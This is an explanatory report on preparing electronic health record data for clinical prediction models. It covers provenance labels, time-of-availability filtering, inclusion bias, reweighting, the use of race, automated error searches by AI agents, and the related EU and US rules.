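Registries and insurance claims can fill some of these gaps. A death registry should include people who died at home, whom Cosmos may miss, and a cancer registry can include patients diagnosed at any hospital in its region. The source has to be independent, because a registry built from the same hospital codes will repeat their errors. Even an independent registry will miss undiagnosed cases.

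A prospective study can look for undiagnosed disease. Researchers store the model's forecasts, then follow the patients and examine all of them on the same schedule, whether or not a doctor suspects disease. To test a forecast of kidney disease, they could give every participant the same blood and urine tests after one year. This takes time and money, and people who agree to take part may be healthier than those who decline.

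Doctors should not see the forecasts during such a study, because acting on them can change the outcome. If 100 patients each have a 30% risk and their doctors respond with a treatment that prevents a third of the events, about 20 events will occur instead of 30, and the forecast will look too high even though it was right. Once the forecasts have proved accurate, a randomised trial can test whether showing them to doctors improves care.

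## Which ways of preparing the data reduce the problems?

The best-supported practice is to give a model only the information that hospital staff had at the time of the forecast. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that breaking this rule raised a model's measured AUC from 0.829 to 0.965. The same model scored only 0.642 on histories limited to what staff had at the time. Evidence for the other practices is thinner, and some of them reduce accuracy or remove real patients from the data.

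### Record where each entry came from

A provenance label shows where an entry in a dataset came from. A useful one would give the original table and row, the time, the author, and whether a person or a language model wrote the first draft. *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology* (Mathes, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) treats information about the origin and processing of a model's input data as a minimum requirement for tracing the model's decisions.

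Labels that record who or what wrote each entry let a team treat doubtful entries differently. For example, a patient's record might wrongly list an old heart attack because a doctor signed an AI-drafted note. Software could use the labels to hold back the diagnosis code until it finds supporting evidence not written by a model, such as a blood test or a hospital stay.

This safeguard would also remove some true diagnoses. Suppose 1,000 codes for old heart attacks come only from AI-drafted notes, and 100 are false while 300 are true but have no other support in the record because the patients were treated at hospitals outside the network. Holding back unsupported codes would remove all 400. A less drastic option is to keep the unsupported codes but give them a different token. If they predict later heart disease less well than other codes do, training will give them less weight.

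Yang and colleagues built software that keeps part of this information. It converts hospital tables into two common research formats, OMOP and MEDS, and links every event to its source file and row. They compared it with two published conversions of a 100-patient sample from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. The published OMOP version had no links to source rows. The published MEDS version kept row identifiers for 95.2% of events but not the names of the tables they came from.

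The software also distinguishes between ordering a drug, dispensing it and giving it to the patient. In one patient's file, for example, a saline flush appears as not given. The full database has 19 million dispensing records, which a cruder conversion could record as drugs that patients received. Converting the records of all 364,673 patients took about eight hours on a 48-core computer, a modest amount of computing. But a link to a row does not show who wrote the row, so if the hospital's record system does not mark AI drafts, later software cannot recover that information.

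Labels are harder to produce for facts that a language model extracts from notes. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) describes a system that links each fact to the notes that mention it, keeps earlier versions of a diagnosis, and records when the model declined to answer. Andrew tested the system on the notes of 1,000 synthetic patients by removing the wording that showed which of two events came first.

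When the edited note included a statement that something was missing, the models almost always declined to answer. Without such a statement, a small medical model, BioClinicalBERT, answered for all 81 test notes, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. A larger general model, Mistral Small, did better, answering for 27.7% of the edited notes compared with 75.6% of the originals. Real notes rarely include a statement of what is missing, so a team should check that the cited passage supports the extracted fact.

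Neither Yang and colleagues nor Andrew tested whether a generative model trained on labelled data invents fewer events. The case for labels is that a team needs them for other safeguards, such as excluding AI-written text or giving it less weight, and for measuring that text's effect.

### Give the model only what staff knew at the time

Every entry has two times: when the event happened and when the information became available. If a nurse takes a blood sample at 8 a.m. and the result arrives at 2 p.m., a forecast made at 10 a.m. should not use the result. The software from Yang and colleagues stores both times, so a team can limit a forecast at time τ to events that satisfy

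time of event ≤ τ and time of availability ≤ τ

Diagnosis codes cause the most trouble because hospitals finalise them after discharge. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors find appendicitis, and the patient develops septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest several days later. If software dates all these diagnoses to admission, the data used for a first-day forecast already include the cardiac arrest.

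Ramadan and colleagues used only such codes to predict death in hospital in MIMIC-IV, and reached an AUC of 0.976. The strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The database's documentation is clear that the codes are assigned after discharge. Yet 37 of 92 studies that used MIMIC data to predict events during a hospital stay included that stay's codes as inputs.

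Yang and colleagues then measured what backdating does to the model itself. They took 131,007 patients with a stay of at least three days and predicted which of them would die by the day after discharge, as 3.2% did. One model learned from histories filtered by the rule above, and another from histories in which all of the stay's diagnoses were dated to admission. These are the AUCs:

| Time of forecast | Filtered training and test | Backdated training and test | Backdated training, filtered test |
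|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours after admission | 0.829 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| 12 hours | 0.839 | 0.969 | 0.660 |
| 24 hours | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.669 |
| 48 hours | 0.863 | 0.963 | 0.694 |

A team that overlooked the problem would publish the figures in the third column, but doctors using the model would see the performance in the last column. The backdated model probably relied on codes such as cardiac arrest, which are missing in the first hours of a real stay, and gave too little weight to earlier illnesses and first test results.

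A third model used the time of each event but ignored delays in reporting. On filtered histories, its AUC was within 0.012 of the filtered model's. Backdated diagnoses, rather than late laboratory results, therefore caused nearly all of the harm here. The experiment used logistic regression on counts of codes, so the effect on a generative model could be larger or smaller.

Comet's histories also place diagnoses at the start of a visit. This is harmless when a forecast starts between visits, because doctors already know the earlier diagnoses, but a forecast made during a visit may use a diagnosis that doctors have not yet made. To avoid this in their tests of early diagnosis, Waxler and colleagues did not start simulations in the middle of the visit at which the diagnosis first appeared. In their test of length of stay, however, the history they gave Comet at admission could include the stay's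 main diagnosis, even if staff settled on it later.

Filtering also removes some information that doctors did have. They may recognise a burn or a broken leg within minutes, but the filter drops the diagnosis if its code has no timestamp of its own. Teams can recover some of these diagnoses from notes and problem lists. Long-term illnesses on file from earlier visits, such as diabetes, are safe to include.

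The filter depends on accurate records of when information became available. When a source gives no such time, the software from Yang and colleagues treats the information as available immediately and marks this as an assumption. This happened for 11% of timed events in MIMIC-IV, 51% in a Johns Hopkins dataset and 99.8% in a University of Colorado dataset, where the filter could do almost nothing about reporting delays. The software also does not track revisions, so a result corrected a week later could appear in its corrected form from the start.

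### Decide who has enough recorded care

To limit gaps in the training data, Comet's developers included only adults who had two successive face-to-face encounters within two years of each other between January 2012 and April 2025.

This rule can exclude people because they have poor access to care. Suppose one person with diabetes has insurance and sees a doctor every six months, while another has none and sees a doctor every three years. The second could have four visits during the period and still not qualify. Someone who has only video appointments would not qualify either.

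Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people with diabetes, and the rule excludes 10% of Group A and 40% of Group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who meet the rule | 900 | 600 |
| Kidney disease among those who meet it | 15% | 15% |
| Kidney disease among those who do not | 30% | 30% |
| True rate of kidney disease | 16.5% | 21% |
| Rate in the training data | 15% | 15% |

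Group B's share of the dataset falls from half to 40%, and its higher rate of kidney disease disappears. Counting each remaining Group B patient 1.5 times would restore the group's share but leave its rate of kidney disease at 15%, because the sicker people are no longer in the data.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) studies selection bias in health records by simulating datasets that contain too many people with health insurance and stable housing and too few with little confidence in medical matters. Although the data are simulated, the pattern is plausible. A team can look for this bias by comparing the race, insurance and neighbourhood of the people it excludes with those of the people it keeps.

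Other inclusion rules have similar side effects. *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve Electronic Health Record* (2025) considers limiting dementia research to patients who have a primary care provider within the health system. These patients tend to have more complete records, but people with a primary care provider are also better educated and better off on average. In the study's cohort, patients with and without such a provider had similar levels of education, so the bias there may be small.

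Records have more gaps for disadvantaged patients, so including everyone doesn't solve the problem. Adjusting the model for each patient's number of visits can create false associations, because illness and treatment both affect how often people see a doctor.

Rules that select patients by their later visits are easy to overlook. To check whether Comet's simulated years looked realistic, Waxler and colleagues included only patients who had another encounter more than a year after the starting point. This ensured that the patients were still in the network, but it left out everyone who died within the year, moved away or lost access to care. Comet's forecasts of office visits, emergency visits and admissions were well calibrated in this group, but they may not be for patients near the end of life, who often need a lot of hospital care.

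Comet also represents gaps with time tokens, which avoid excluding people but do not distinguish a healthy year from a year of care elsewhere. A team with access to insurance claims could use one gap token for months when the patient had insurance but no claims, and another for months with no information. However, claims are often unavailable, especially for people without insurance.

### Rebalance the groups

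Reweighting makes some patients count more than others during training. In a common version, called reweighing, each patient's weight is

(share of patients in the group × share of patients with the outcome) ÷ share of patients with both

For patients without the outcome, the formula uses the shares without it. Here is an example with 1,000 patients, of whom 27% have a long hospital stay:

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
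|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, long stay | 240 | 0.90 | 216 |
| Group A, short stay | 560 | 1.04 | 584 |
| Group B, long stay | 30 | 1.80 | 54 |
| Group B, short stay | 170 | 0.86 | 146 |

Before weighting, 30% of Group A and 15% of Group B had a long stay. After weighting, 27% of both groups did. Weighting corrects the data if hospitals were discharging Group B patients too early, but distorts them if Group B patients recover faster. The method produces the same weights in both cases. It also gives by far the largest weight to a group of only 30 people, so a few unusual patients can have a large effect.

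Oversampling repeats patients from a rare category. If that category is an outcome, the model will overestimate its risk. Raising a disease from 1% to 10% of the training data multiplies its odds by 11, so the model would predict a risk of about 37% for a patient whose real risk is 5%. In some tests of Comet, Waxler and colleagues repeated rare cases until they had at least 500, then weighted the results to restore the original proportions. Teams that oversample for training need a similar correction.

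A third approach is to build fairness into a synthetic data generator. Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) did this in *FairTabGen* by prompting GPT-4o. They gave it 200 of the 418,640 records in their MIMIC-IV cohort and asked for new, varied records with similar patterns. In the prompt, they named race as the sensitive trait and asked for data that matched the examples in "causal fairness". To simplify the task, they reduced race to two categories, white and Black.

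They then trained a decision-tree model on the synthetic records to predict which hospital stays would last more than four days, and tested it on real patients. They measured fairness in two ways: the average change in a prediction when only the patient's race changes, and the difference between Black and white patients in the share predicted to have a long stay. For both, lower is better. DECAF and CLLM are earlier generators:

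| Training data and model | AUC | Change when race changes | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records, decision trees | 0.851 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| Real records, logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| DECAF, decision trees | 0.816 | 0.097 | 0.012 |
| CLLM, decision trees | 0.639 | 0.081 | 0.024 |
| FairTabGen, decision trees | 0.644 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

FairTabGen nearly eliminated the difference between groups, but the model lost more than half of its advantage over random guessing. These results may be connected, because a model that gave every patient the same forecast would get zero, the best possible score, on both fairness measures. Small gaps are therefore weak evidence of fairness when a model barely distinguishes between patients. Logistic regression trained on the real records alone kept far more accuracy and also had small gaps.

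Nagesh and colleagues describe the method's predictive performance as competitive, partly because its precision (0.905) and recall (0.969) were both higher than with real data. These figures are hard to reconcile with the AUC, because a model that reached them on the same patients as the model trained on real records should have an AUC far above 0.644. Elsewhere the paper defines precision and recall as measures of how realistic and varied the synthetic records are, so the two figures may not measure predictive performance.

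The prompt also did not control the mix of patients. Although it specified that the records should follow the distribution of the examples, the share of Black patients rose from 18% in the real data to 49% in the synthetic data. FairTabGen's main advantage is that it needs only 200 real records, so it should be compared with a model trained directly on those 200.

### Should race stay in the data?

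A team can hide race from the model or delete it from the dataset. The case for hiding it is that race is a poor stand-in for biology and often reflects access to care. A model that uses race can learn to recommend less treatment for people whom doctors used to undertreat.

Until 2021, for example, American laboratories widely used a formula that multiplied the estimate of kidney function by about 1.16 for Black patients. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 therefore got 21, which was above the limit of 20 for joining the transplant waiting list. In 2021, two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race.

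The case for using race is that a model without it can estimate everyone's risk wrongly. Suppose two groups of equal size have true risks of 12% and 8%, and nothing else in their records explains the difference. Without race, the model would estimate everyone's risk at 10%. A hospital that offers screening to people with a risk above 11% would then screen nobody, even though the 12% group should qualify.

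Hiding race also leaves some information about it in other entries, as in Delphi-2M. A stricter method, which Nagesh and colleagues also tried, removes the correlation between race and every other variable. But this can also remove medical information, such as part of the signal from sickle cell disease, which is much more common in people of African descent.

Comet uses race for some patients but not for others. Its histories start with a race token, but the model's input is limited to 8,192 tokens. Many patients have longer records, and the software cuts off the oldest part of these, including race, sex and age. An audit should therefore check these patients separately.

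Deleting race from the dataset is much harder to justify than hiding it from the model, because without that data nobody can check whether forecasts are equally reliable for Black and white patients. A reasonable approach is to keep race for audits, train the model with and without it, and compare calibration in each group. If the forecast will determine who gets treatment, the team should also ask why race improves it. If race helps because one group was undertreated in the past, that is a reason to change the group's care rather than to forecast that the undertreatment will continue.

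### Search for impossible and contradictory entries

Software can search a dataset for errors before training. The simplest method uses fixed rules, such as a permitted range for each measurement. Yang and colleagues wrote 55 checks and planted 28 faults in their data. The checks found all 28, but only 13 when the researchers left out the 21 checks that compare the converted data with the source records, reference tables and settings. A standard tool for OMOP data found five of the nine planted faults it could have detected.

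The perfect score is limited evidence that the checks work, because the researchers chose both the faults and the checks. The checks also mainly catch mistakes made during conversion, so they would miss a false diagnosis in a signed note.

AI agents can search for errors more freely. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents a sample of MIMIC-IV with planted errors, spanning eight tables and more than 800,000 rows in total. Some values were impossible, for example because of a shifted decimal point or a wrong unit. Other records contradicted each other or did not fit the patient's age or sex.

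There were eight tasks, four of which told the agent what kind of error to look for. To pass, an agent had to find every planted error, and at least 10% of the rows it flagged had to be real errors. Each agent had one attempt per task:

| Agent | Tasks passed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 8 | 10 minutes | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 8 | 13 minutes | $5.99 |
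| GPT-6 Sol | 3 of 8 | 18 minutes | $4.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 8 | 15 minutes | $5.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 of 8 | 12 minutes | $4.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 of 8 | 10 minutes | $2.24 |

An agent could fail a task despite finding most of the errors. On a task that combined all the error types, Opus 5.5 found all 69 planted errors, while Sonnet 5.5 found 58 and failed. Ten of the 11 errors Sonnet missed were shifted decimal points in prescriptions, so it overlooked almost all errors of that type. A team could reduce this risk by giving an agent a list of checks to complete or by combining the results of several agents. Each search costs a few dollars, so running several is affordable.

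Checking false alarms would probably cost more than running the agents. Opus 5.5 flagged 156 rows on the combined task, and about 32 of them did not count as errors. The full MIMIC-IV database has roughly a thousand times as many rows as the data in that task, so a search would produce about 32,000 false alarms at the same rate. Reviewing them at one minute each would take more than 500 hours.

Planted errors are probably easier to find than many real ones. A dose ten times too high is easier to notice than an invented heart attack in the record of a 70-year-old smoker. The results therefore support using agents to find contradictions, but they are not evidence that agents can find plausible false statements.

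Marking a suspicious value is usually safer than deleting it, because very ill patients also have extreme values. Some errors can also be repaired. In the Colorado dataset, temperatures were labeled Celsius, but their range fitted Fahrenheit. A rule that deleted impossible temperatures could have removed nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues instead treated the values as Fahrenheit and marked the change. They acknowledge that this is an interpretation, and marking it lets later users disagree with it.

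### Which standards are binding?

Two sets of recommendations cover many of these practices. The principles from Mathes and colleagues come from a group of specialists in cancer, AI, ethics and policy, with support from Cancer Core Europe, a network of seven cancer centres. The STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024, are the work of an international project with more than 350 participants from 58 countries. This is how they compare with the main laws and official guidance:

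| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for precision oncology | A description of data sources, duplicates, missing data, collection dates and patients' backgrounds | Advice |
| STANDING Together | A description of who is in a dataset, who is missing and which groups a model could harm | Advice |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Representative data with as few errors as possible, and a search for bias | Binding law, but not yet in application for medical devices |
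| US rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Reasonable efforts to find decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination | Binding on health organisations that receive federal funds |
| US certification rule for health record software | Information about a predictive tool's training data, inputs and fairness | A condition of certification, which the government proposed to drop in December 2025 |
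| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | An explanation of which tools count as medical devices | Advice on how the agency reads a binding law |

The advice is based mostly on expert agreement. Mathes and colleagues illustrate their principles with a thought experiment about a patient with a rare cancer of the uterus, but this does not test whether following the principles reduces errors. STANDING Together has 29 recommendations, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. A team can follow all 29 and still have a biased dataset, but others will be able to see more of its gaps.

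The EU AI Act goes further because it sets requirements for the data themselves. It classes a medical AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The training data of a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors", and developers must check the data for gaps and possible biases. Under strict conditions, the Act lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which supports keeping race available for audits. Mathes and colleagues note that a clinic may also count as a provider, and so have these duties, if it modifies a general language model or runs one itself.

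Mathes and colleagues say the Act becomes mandatory in August 2026, but the original law set August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. On either timetable, the data requirements do not yet apply to these devices in December 2026.

American rules focus more on disclosure and use than on the quality of training data. Since May 2025, the Section 1557 duty has required health organisations to make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use race as an input, but it does not ban that use. The certification rule requires developers of record software to disclose the criteria for including patients in the training data. This could cover a model such as Curiosity if the requirement is still in force when Epic builds the model into its software.

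US law exempts some decision tools for professionals from FDA regulation as medical devices. One condition is that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. A risk calculated from 100 simulated futures gives them little to review, so a tool that reports such a risk may not qualify.
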